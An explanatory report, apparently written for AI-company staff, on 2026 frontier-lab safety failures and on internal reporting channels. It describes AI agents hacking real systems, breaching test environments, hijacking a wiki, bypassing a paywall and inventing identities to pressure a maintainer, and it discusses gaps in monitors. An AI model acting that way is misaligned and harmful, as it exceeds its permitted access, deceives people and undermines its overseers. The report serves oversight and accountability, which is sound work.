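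OpenAI had a reason to leave off the safeguard that makes a model refuse to hack, since it would spoil a test of the model's hacking ability. That reason doesn't apply to monitors, which can watch a model without changing its score.

OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. But a company can monitor most of its AI activity and still leave most of the risk unmonitored. Suppose Tern runs 10,000 AI sessions a week and monitors 98% of them, leaving out only 200 hacking tests. If an ordinary session has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious incident and a hacking test has a 1 in 1,000 chance, Tern can expect 0.098 incidents a week in the monitored sessions and 0.2 in the unmonitored ones, so about two thirds of incidents would happen in unmonitored sessions.

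The strongest evidence that competition contributed to the breach concerns the missing monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a letter from twenty House Democrats, which cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring of the newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to the letter, OpenAI didn't mention the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter on August 31.

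If the report is accurate, executives put a deadline ahead of a precaution that would later have mattered. Rivals are an obvious reason for a tight deadline, though a company without rivals might also hurry to bring in revenue.

Competition explains the other failures less well. The team that saw the agents in May could have alerted the security leaders in minutes without delaying any launch. A similar accident also happened at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body under no pressure to launch anything. During one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to an Anthropic account summarised by Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. Models had probably become too capable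 for the way many organisations were testing them.

To address the missing monitors and the slow response, OpenAI is requiring monitors on tests of its most capable models and setting clearer rules for who must respond to an alert, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

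Under that rule, the test flagged on June 27 would have stopped if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, since responders had confirmed that the activity was real. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on how OpenAI classifies alerts. An employee could check how many alerts OpenAI has classed as severe since August, how many of those led to a pause and how long each pause took.

OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the events of the breach, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That is an improvement, but the test was easy because OpenAI had used what it learned from this breach to make the monitors better at spotting the same behaviour. A better test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had never seen. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the monitoring OpenAI used up to July 21. OpenAI said it had fixed those that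 affected systems in use, though METR hadn't verified this. The monitors also rely heavily on models' written reasoning, and the AI Security Institute has warned that models are becoming harder to monitor.

### The Preparedness team and the departures

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the breach. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

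The two sides agree on much of the new arrangement, in which senior staff within existing teams are each responsible for a different danger. Nobody seems to have lost their job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams, superalignment and AGI readiness.

Splitting the work can help, because specialists who sit with the engineers may spot problems sooner, and warnings sent to a central team can pile up unread. But a specialist inside a product team may find it harder to object to that team's launch, and specialists in two subjects may each fail to deal with a danger that spans both. This happened to some extent with the July breach, a cybersecurity incident caused by models pursuing goals nobody had given them.

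The Next Web argues that no single team now has an overview. That may overstate the change, because OpenAI still has its Safety Advisory Group. This committee of safety leaders from across the company assesses models' capabilities and whether their safeguards are adequate. However, it reviews work done by others, so it can't replace staff who have time to do that work.

Several senior people left OpenAI around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. It also cites a Wired report that the teams that align OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation.

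OpenAI lost experience through these departures, but they don't prove that it cares less about safety. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also left, and one source described the wider wave of exits as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. A replacement may be just as capable. Staff can learn more by listing what each person who left did, then checking who does it now, how much time they have for it, and what power they have to object.

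There is little evidence that competition drove the reorganisation. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and described the changes as streamlining. Axios also reported that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman hoped to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. That goal gives OpenAI a motive to concentrate on its products, but no public evidence connects this motive to the decision on Preparedness or to any particular safety leader's departure.

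The Next Web suggested judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced its next pause itself or left somebody else to discover it. OpenAI passed that test once, in October, when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and Jain said the model had not met its safety standards, according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Some of OpenAI's agents had recently exceeded their instructions, including by accessing US government websites without authorisation. So OpenAI can still delay a model under the new structure, at least when the problems are already obvious.

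### Anthropic's incidents and monitoring

Anthropic had its own failures that summer. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic said its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic has confirmed that during an internal statistics project, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. The company said Claude had not accessed individual voters' records.

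In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report covering February to July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automated filters, that help protect against known chemical and biological weapons (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), and it revised its past risk rating for that danger.

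A faulty filter is less alarming than a break-in, because it does harm only if someone exploits it. But eleven months is a long time for such a gap to last at a company that depends on filters to sell models this capable. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting the gap itself. Competition may have drawn attention away from maintenance, but nobody has published evidence of that, and companies with no rivals also neglect to check their safeguards.

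Anthropic's monitoring has had more outside testing than most. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company looking for weaknesses in the monitoring and found some, though METR judged that they would be very hard for the models of early 2026 to exploit. Anthropic would need to repeat the exercise as its models improve.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Anthropic's safety practices now have to keep up with faster progress. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on unreleased models.

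The estimate is uncertain. The rate was 1.9 times the old one on METR's main benchmark measure, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation.

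If the rate really has doubled, a safety team working at the same speed does half as much checking for each step in capability. Anthropic allows itself six months between Risk Reports, and models would now improve about as much in that time as they used to in a year.

Anthropic could keep up by using AI to speed up its safety work too. That would help with writing tests and reading records, but less with decisions that need a person. A company that relies on its models to check its models also needs a way to know that their checks are reliable.

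**METR thought the August Risk Report understated the acceleration.** In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private wording was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

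The public wording was accurate as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered because two is also the threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. Someone who read only the public version would have thought the company was below that threshold, when according to the private version it might have crossed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

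Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. It told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic already had. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion and hadn't seen the unredacted assessment. On November 10 Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

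Anthropic had reasons to prefer a figure below two, since crossing a threshold brings extra duties and attention, but there is no public evidence that competition influenced the wording. Anthropic had also published other estimates of its acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that about six weeks before METR's assessment, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the figure at 1.5 or more.

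### What outside evaluators could see and publish

Anthropic gave METR far more access than evaluators usually get, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

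Here Anthropic openly gives competition as a reason for disclosing less. There is also a safety reason, because publishing a faster way to build AI could speed up the race. Both reasons support the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which mattered more. Letting a government body or an auditor read the full version would partly solve this, since neither would use it to build a rival model.

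Redactions alone are a poor measure of openness. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The November evaluators had to leave out much more, but they had also seen much more, and readers learned more from them.

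More worryingly, Anthropic withdrew one of the planned checks midway through the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. The check would have examined how the company divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the figure was bad. But the split would be one of the best measures of whether safety work is keeping up, and it would be harder to make look good than a policy document. Employees who know the split could compare it with last year's.

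Evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with companies. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a further external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't.

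### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is much less evidence about the other American developers. Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies that built them. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published but had no control over its conclusions. METR had better access than most outsiders have had, but one exercise in early 2026 can't show whether Google's or Meta's practices have since improved or declined.

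Meta also said after the Hugging Face breach that its models had hacked real systems in testing. This disclosure makes Meta look worse than a company with no reported incidents, perhaps unfairly. OpenAI's agents were inside the company's own systems for weeks before its leaders understood what was happening, so another developer could have had a similar incident without noticing. A lack of reported incidents is therefore reassuring only if the company can describe the monitoring that would have caught one.

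Google's 2025 delay with the Gemini model card is evidence about its disclosure, but little evidence about how it monitors models under test today. Given OpenAI's failure, an employee at Google would want to ask whether monitors cover hacking tests that run with safeguards off, and whether the person who receives an alert at night can stop the test.

xAI is the hardest to assess. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with on risk assessments. xAI isn't on the list, though it could have used other evaluators. Its silence in the latest Safety Index survey supports a low grade for disclosure, but leaves no reliable starting point from which to measure a decline in testing or monitoring. The same lack of evidence makes it impossible to blame competition for one. The audit that SpaceX, xAI's owner, has promised under the Accord could supply a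 starting point if the company publishes the results.

### Pauses and delayed releases

The strongest evidence that safety practices haven't simply declined is that OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays despite competition. After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on the latest models it planned to release. It moved staff to security and alignment, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also delayed Astra, which it released in September.

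Anthropic held back a model before any comparable public disaster. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could use its hacking ability to find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with added safeguards. Limiting access for two months cost Anthropic sales, although it also advertised how powerful the model was. Later in the year Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

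These decisions show that companies don't always put competition first. They are weaker evidence about routine practice, because a public accident puts new pressures on a company. By the end of August, OpenAI had received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A pause under those conditions may reflect safety concerns, legal advice or both.

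OpenAI also lost much more through the pause than it would have by monitoring the hacking tests. Monitoring would have used some computing power and staff time, while the breach delayed its most important research for weeks. An employee could cite this to a manager who says the schedule leaves no room for a safeguard.

The pauses may also have been easier because they overlapped. In the earlier two-lab example, each company is more willing to take precautions when it can see its rival doing the same. Both leading developers were slowing some of their work in autumn 2026, though neither has said it paused because the other did.

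How much a pause helps depends on the work a company does before it ends. OpenAI wrote that it would go ahead with its largest run after it had validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models were aligned, but it didn't specify how much evidence would be enough. Employees can ask for that threshold during the pause, before a rival's next launch gives the company a reason to settle for less.

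## Raising a concern inside the company

An employee who finds a gap in testing usually can't close it alone, because someone with more authority has to change the schedule, pay for monitors or delay the launch. Colleagues are the quickest people to ask, and the employee can show confidential evidence to those who are cleared to see it.

### A test cut from ten days to three

Tern, the invented company, is about to launch a model. In January its safety committee approved a plan that gives testers ten working days to find out whether a new model can break into computer systems without help. On Monday an evaluator notices that the test will now run from Wednesday to Friday, with the launch the following Tuesday. The launch manager explains in a message that Tern must launch the same day as its closest rival, Kestrel.

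The evaluator's first draft of a complaint is angry:

> We're gutting our safety tests to keep up with Kestrel. Leadership obviously doesn't care any more and somebody is going to get hurt. We need to start taking this seriously.

Even if all of that is true, a manager can reply "we do take it seriously" and change nothing. The draft also accuses people of motives that the evaluator can't see, so they may end up arguing about motives instead of the test.

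A better version separates what the evaluator saw from what they inferred. They saw two schedules and a message, and inferred that a shorter test will miss something and that the safety committee doesn't know about the change. Either inference could be wrong, since another team may have automated most of the tasks, or the committee may have approved the change last week.

The evaluator also needs to name the rule or risk at stake. Tern's safety framework promises only "appropriate testing", so a three-day test may not break it. The January plan is more useful because it specifies ten days. The records of Tern's last two models are even more useful, because this test found seven serious problems in those models, four of them after the third day. Seven is a small number, but the manager can check it.

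The second draft reads:

> On Monday the schedule for the hacking test changed from ten working days to three. The launch manager gave Kestrel's launch date as the reason. The plan the safety committee approved in January requires ten days. On our last two models this test found seven serious problems, four of them after day three. I don't know whether the committee approved the change, or whether another team is covering the tasks we'd drop. We could run all ten days before launch, launch on Tuesday but limit the hacking functions to approved customers until the test ends, or launch after three days of testing. Could you tell me by noon on Thursday who decided to shorten the test, which option we're taking, and, if it's the third, who is accepting the risk?

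The second option lets the manager fix most of the problem without delaying the launch. The last question is worth asking even if the evaluator expects to lose the argument, because a schedule can change without anyone deciding that the extra risk is acceptable.

The evaluator should send this from a work account and keep the evidence on company systems. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for example, using unapproved communication channels is misconduct, and so is taking documents outside the company's IT system unless the law protects it. If the evaluator forwards the schedule to a personal address, the company could focus on that instead of the complaint about the test.

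An employee who loses their job also loses access to notes stored at work. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that a lawyer can help an employee document the problem in ways the law protects. It's better to see the lawyer before a dispute starts.

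### Choosing whom to tell

The evaluator could take the note to four kinds of recipient.

| Recipient | Power to act | Independence | Exposure of the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Can often restore a few days of testing, but can rarely delay a launch | Low if the manager has to meet the same deadline | Named, but the request looks like ordinary work |
| Safety committee | Can usually recommend a delay, though executives may overrule it | Moderate, since members know the subject but answer to the same executives | Named, and may have gone over the manager's head |
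| Anonymous channel | None of its own, because whoever runs it has to persuade someone else | Depends on who reads the reports | Lowest, unless few people knew the facts |
| Board, or its safety committee | Can overrule executives | Highest on paper, but directors get most of their information from executives | High, and hard to undo |

The manager is usually the best person to ask first, because a change like this may have an innocent explanation and the manager can find out in an hour. This doesn't apply if the manager ordered the cut or has punished people for objecting before.

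Anonymity protects an employee less when few people know the facts. If only five people received the launch manager's message, an anonymous report that quotes it has five possible authors. A report that cites only the schedule, which 60 people can open, is safer but gives an investigator less to work with. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. Its anonymous Integrity Line reduces this problem by letting Compliance staff ask the reporter questions without learning the reporter's identity.

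### Asking for a decision, then escalating

The evaluator asked for an answer by Thursday because Tern can still extend the test then. Formal channels tend to be slower. For reports of misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge them within two business days and give an update within 30 days. If Tern had the same deadlines and the evaluator raised the concern on Monday only through Tern's formal channel, the update could arrive 22 days after the launch.

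Suppose the manager replies on Wednesday that another team has automated the remaining tasks and will run them on the final version of the model by Friday. The evaluator can confirm this with the other team and then drop the matter. It is important that the tests use the final version. According to AIWI, insiders reported in 2025 that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of some models instead of the ones it released.

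Suppose instead that the manager replies, "We have to match Kestrel." This reply explains the cut but doesn't identify who accepted the risk. The evaluator should then send the same note to the safety committee, attach the manager's answer and tell the manager. If the committee hasn't replied by Friday, the note should go next to Compliance or its equivalent and, if the company allows it, to the board's safety committee. The evaluator should add only a record of who answered and what they decided at each step, because an angrier version would be easier to dismiss.

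The evaluator also has to decide when to stop pressing the concern. OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, then under the policy, disagreement alone doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. This is sensible for most disagreements, since no company could function if every lost argument went to the board. But people can debate in good faith and still launch a dangerous model. The evaluator has a stronger case for going further if the decision-makers never saw the four late findings, or saw them and gave no reason for discounting them.

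### What the companies' policies promise

Most of these steps depend on the company's own rules, which employees at some frontier developers can't compare with anyone else's. In July 2025, AIWI started a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI, which had published its policy in October 2024, replaced it with a longer one in January 2026. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the narrower policy that Anthropic published in December 2025.

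| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| **Who may report** | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and external evaluators |
| **Anonymity** | Yes, in speech or writing | Yes, through the vendor NAVEX |
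| **Who examines the report** | Compliance and subject experts, who may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| **Deadlines** | 2 business days to acknowledge and 30 days to update, for misconduct | None in AIWI's summary |
| **Protection** | Bans retaliation, including for reports to outside authorities | Treats these internal reports as legally protected from retaliation |
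| **Published outcomes** | No regular figures | No regular figures, but a promise of monitoring and of internal and external reviews |

AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. It had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old version and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy, so it's unclear how much the recommendations influenced the changes.

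AIWI lists the deadlines among the improvements, but the policy sets them only for misconduct. For an AI safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this isn't a formal investigation. Compliance can close the matter once it finds that the right people were involved, even if their decision was bad.

How a report is classified can therefore affect how OpenAI handles it. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but treats intentional violations of its policies on safe testing as misconduct. If Tern had OpenAI's rules, an evaluator with evidence that someone knowingly broke the January plan should say so in the report, because a credible report of misconduct gets an investigator and a deadline.

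AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy lacks a way to appeal, a direct route for staff to the board's safety committee and a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may handle some of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report can't rely on a procedure they haven't been told about.

A different weakness in Anthropic's policy is that employees normally report concerns to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people who decide whether the company can go ahead under its framework. An employee who thinks a launch breaks the framework would therefore be reporting it to someone who approved the launch. The route to the president helps only if the employee frames the report as a complaint about the officer.

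The policy also covers only breaches of the framework. Anthropic turned some of its duties into goals in February 2026, so fewer concerns probably count as breaches. Anthropic has separate policies for other kinds of misconduct, but it hadn't published them when AIWI wrote. It posted an update to its framework reporting policy in March 2026.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their full whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI, so outsiders can't compare their rules on anonymity, investigation or deadlines. xAI said it had a private policy in its survey answers, which are recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Meta described parts of its policy to the institute the following year. California now requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, though a company can have one without publishing the rules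 behind it.

Secrecy also affects the people these policies are supposed to help. On its campaign page, AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. An employee can read a public policy at home, or show it to a lawyer, without anyone at work noticing.

### The warnings OpenAI's executives received

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach had a concern much like the Tern evaluator's. The New York Times revealed their warnings on September 29, in a story that Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

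In emails to top executives, the two employees linked the poor monitoring of tests to their worries about how well the company could judge its newest models' abilities and whether it could keep the models secure. Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly to keep the releases on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

The Times saw messages containing the warning, so that part is well documented. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who are unnamed and weren't authorised to speak publicly. The story also doesn't name the executives, give a date more exact than "months before", or establish that the two asked for monitors on the hacking tests in particular. But those were tests of OpenAI's newest models, and the company ran them without monitors.

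A fuller version in Chinese, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), reports that the two employees said staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company ignored them or acted too slowly each time. The Times also saw messages in which staff asked whether the software OpenAI used for everyday security had flaws. Employees said that many daily security decisions were up to the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and that Sam Altman wasn't closely involved.

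OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every report seriously and has internal channels for safety concerns. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its practices faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. His reported reply didn't address what the executives had told the two employees.

This warning reached top executives, whereas many fail because they never reach anyone with the power to act. The executives could presumably have ordered more monitoring, but they also wanted to release the models on time, and their answer was about the release date. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone without a stake in the date decided on the request, or that anyone formally accepted the risk of testing without better monitoring.

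OpenAI's formal process might not have helped. Its policy lists weak monitoring as an example of a safety concern, but the review is meant to determine whether the right people are deciding with enough information. Executives who had read the emails might meet that standard without adding any monitoring. A stricter process would require them to state which tests would run unmonitored and for how long, and to get the agreement of someone who isn't responsible for the launch.

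Taking a concern to the board doesn't guarantee a better response. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, five unnamed people said that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones they didn't work on.

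OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled storage. The board may have acted without the people who complained hearing about it. But one of the sources also said that in August 2026, just after the breach, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. If so, the company could find the staff once it faced a public disaster.

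### Evidence from other industries

There is very little data on internal reporting at AI companies, but the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch have studied it at listed US companies. They obtained records of more than a million internal reports from NAVEX, the reporting-system vendor that Anthropic uses. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they compared how much employees used their company's reporting system with the lawsuits and fines the company faced later.

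Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. In a 2018 summary for *Harvard Business Review*, the researchers wrote that an increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between an average company and one with more reports than five in six others.

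The study was observational, so it can't show that the reports prevented lawsuits. Well-run companies may simply get more reports and fewer lawsuits. The results also apply only partly to AI safety. Most workplace reports are about things like harassment or fraud, where an investigator can find out what happened and whether it broke a rule. The Tern evaluator is worried about something that hasn't happened and might not break any rule. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of how well a company handles such a concern, because it could ignore a small risk of catastrophe for years without anyone suing.

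The lesson that a lack of complaints isn't reassuring probably does carry over. A safety team that has raised no concerns in a year of rushed launches may have given up on the reporting channel or never heard of it.

Employees also need to know the risks of reporting internally. According to figures AIWI cites from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside their company, as had 95% of people in the retaliation cases it documented. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator.

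The figures don't describe the same group, so their ratio isn't a real estimate of the risk. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The figures are also a poor guide to the chance that an ordinary internal report leads to retaliation, since most of those never reach the SEC. But they are a reason to get legal advice early when a concern is serious. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, goes further and advises people generally to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers. With a three-day test, an evaluator who follows that advice could bypass the only people able to extend the test in time.

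AIWI has also documented six named whistleblowers at AI and large technology companies. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and each case was followed by some change at the company. Jack Poulson, for instance, spent about a month asking for answers inside Google about a censored search engine for China before he resigned. These cases can't show how often internal reports succeed, because AIWI chose them from cases that had become public. That selection leaves out concerns settled internally, as would happen if a manager at Tern restored the seven days of testing.

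### Telling a working channel from one that absorbs complaints

A reporting channel can look efficient even if its reports rarely lead to changes. Suppose Tern's channel received 30 safety reports last year. Staff acknowledged each one within two days and closed them all within a month, but only one led to a change, such as a longer test or a new safeguard. Kestrel's channel also received 30 reports and took twice as long to handle them, but they led to eight changes. Kestrel's channel is probably better, though an employee would want to read a few closed cases to check whether Kestrel's staff had simply reported more serious problems.

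AIWI wants companies to publish figures like these, including the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, how often reporters faced retaliation and how satisfied they were. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* noted that no major AI company published data on outcomes. Anthropic has come closest, by informally sharing some information on the use of its channel as part of a METR review.

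Employees can ask for the figures themselves, preferably before they have anything to report. They can also ask who decides complaints about executives, whether that person can delay a launch, and what the company changed after its last serious safety report. If Compliance can't give even an anonymised example of such a change, the channel may never have changed a decision.

Another bad sign is that employees' reports get attention only when they know the right people. The security researcher Patrick Wardle had this problem as an outsider reporting to OpenAI in September 2026. His team used the company's official programme to report a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations, but the report got no attention until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, according to 凤凰网. They responded promptly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

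How a company treats people who speak up also affects whether others will. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed, told its safety committees in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. Even if OpenAI is right that the three mishandled sensitive information, colleagues who can't tell what counts as mishandling may stay silent.

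If OpenAI's channel receives fewer reports this winter, the company may have fixed problems, or people may be afraid to report them. The share of anonymous reports would help distinguish the two. If that share rises while the total falls, fear is the more likely explanation.

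## Sharing safety information outside the company

People who work on AI safety often talk to outsiders. They ask an external evaluator whether a result looks odd, compare methods with a nonprofit, or have dinner with a former colleague. Most of these conversations are a normal part of work or friendship, but some can get them fired, and they can't always tell in advance which ones.

### What binds an employee

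A confidentiality agreement usually covers everything an employee learned at work that the company hasn't published, and it still applies after they leave. Suppose the evaluator at Tern, the invented company that cut its hacking test from ten days to three, wants to ask a former colleague whether three days is enough. Telling the colleague about the new schedule would breach the agreement, even though the colleague designed the test, because the schedule is still confidential and the colleague lost their clearance when they left.

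Tern can allow some conversations by signing a contract with an external evaluator. Even then, what each employee may share depends on their job. If Tern asks one of its own evaluators to explain the hacking test to the outside team, that employee may answer questions about the test, but probably not about the design of Tern's next model, even if the outside team asks and the answer would help. A safety group without a contract isn't entitled to any of this information unless someone with authority at Tern approves it.

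Finding out where the limits are is financially risky for employees. Many people at AI companies hold much of their wealth in company shares or similar units, which they may be able to sell only when the company arranges a sale. Units are "vested" once the employee has earned them, but the terms may still let the company cancel them or exclude their owner from a sale. Someone with $1 million in units and $50,000 in the bank won't want to risk the units to find out what a vague clause means.

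A non-disparagement agreement, in which a person promises not to criticise a company, goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it can cover facts that are already public. If Tern published its three-day schedule, a former employee could call it reckless without breaching a confidentiality agreement, but might breach a non-disparagement agreement.

### Legitimate secrets and embarrassing ones

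Companies have good reasons to protect security details, which could help attackers, and model designs, which could help rivals. Some secrets belong to other people, such as a customer's files or an unfixed flaw in another firm's software.

A company can also use the same reasons to hide embarrassing facts, because a safety failure often reveals something about security too. Disclosing that it doesn't monitor its hacking tests, for example, might help an attacker slightly, but it would hurt the company's reputation much more. It helps to ask whether the information would still be useful to an attacker or a rival after the company had fixed the problem, and whether the company could remove the dangerous details and release the rest.

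OpenAI released a warning of this kind about GPT-6 Astra. As Koch and his co-authors point out, the company acknowledged in its documentation that the model was harder to monitor. Outsiders can act on that warning without knowing how OpenAI designed the model.

OpenAI's handling of another incident is harder to defend. Its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company knew for months but disclosed the incident only after independent researchers did. A company may need time to investigate and warn the victim, but it's hard to think of a legitimate secret that would require a delay of months. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure.

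The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, alleges that OpenAI has also refused to give investigators details of every incident it knows about. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, the need to protect designs from rivals is a poor explanation for the refusal, because an attorney general doesn't build AI models. A company under investigation does have other reasons to say little.

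An employee who decides that a secret is merely embarrassing may be right and still be in breach of contract.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who didn't sign its exit paperwork within 60 days risked losing their vested equity. The terms also barred signers from revealing the promise, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who didn't criticise the company had agreed not to.

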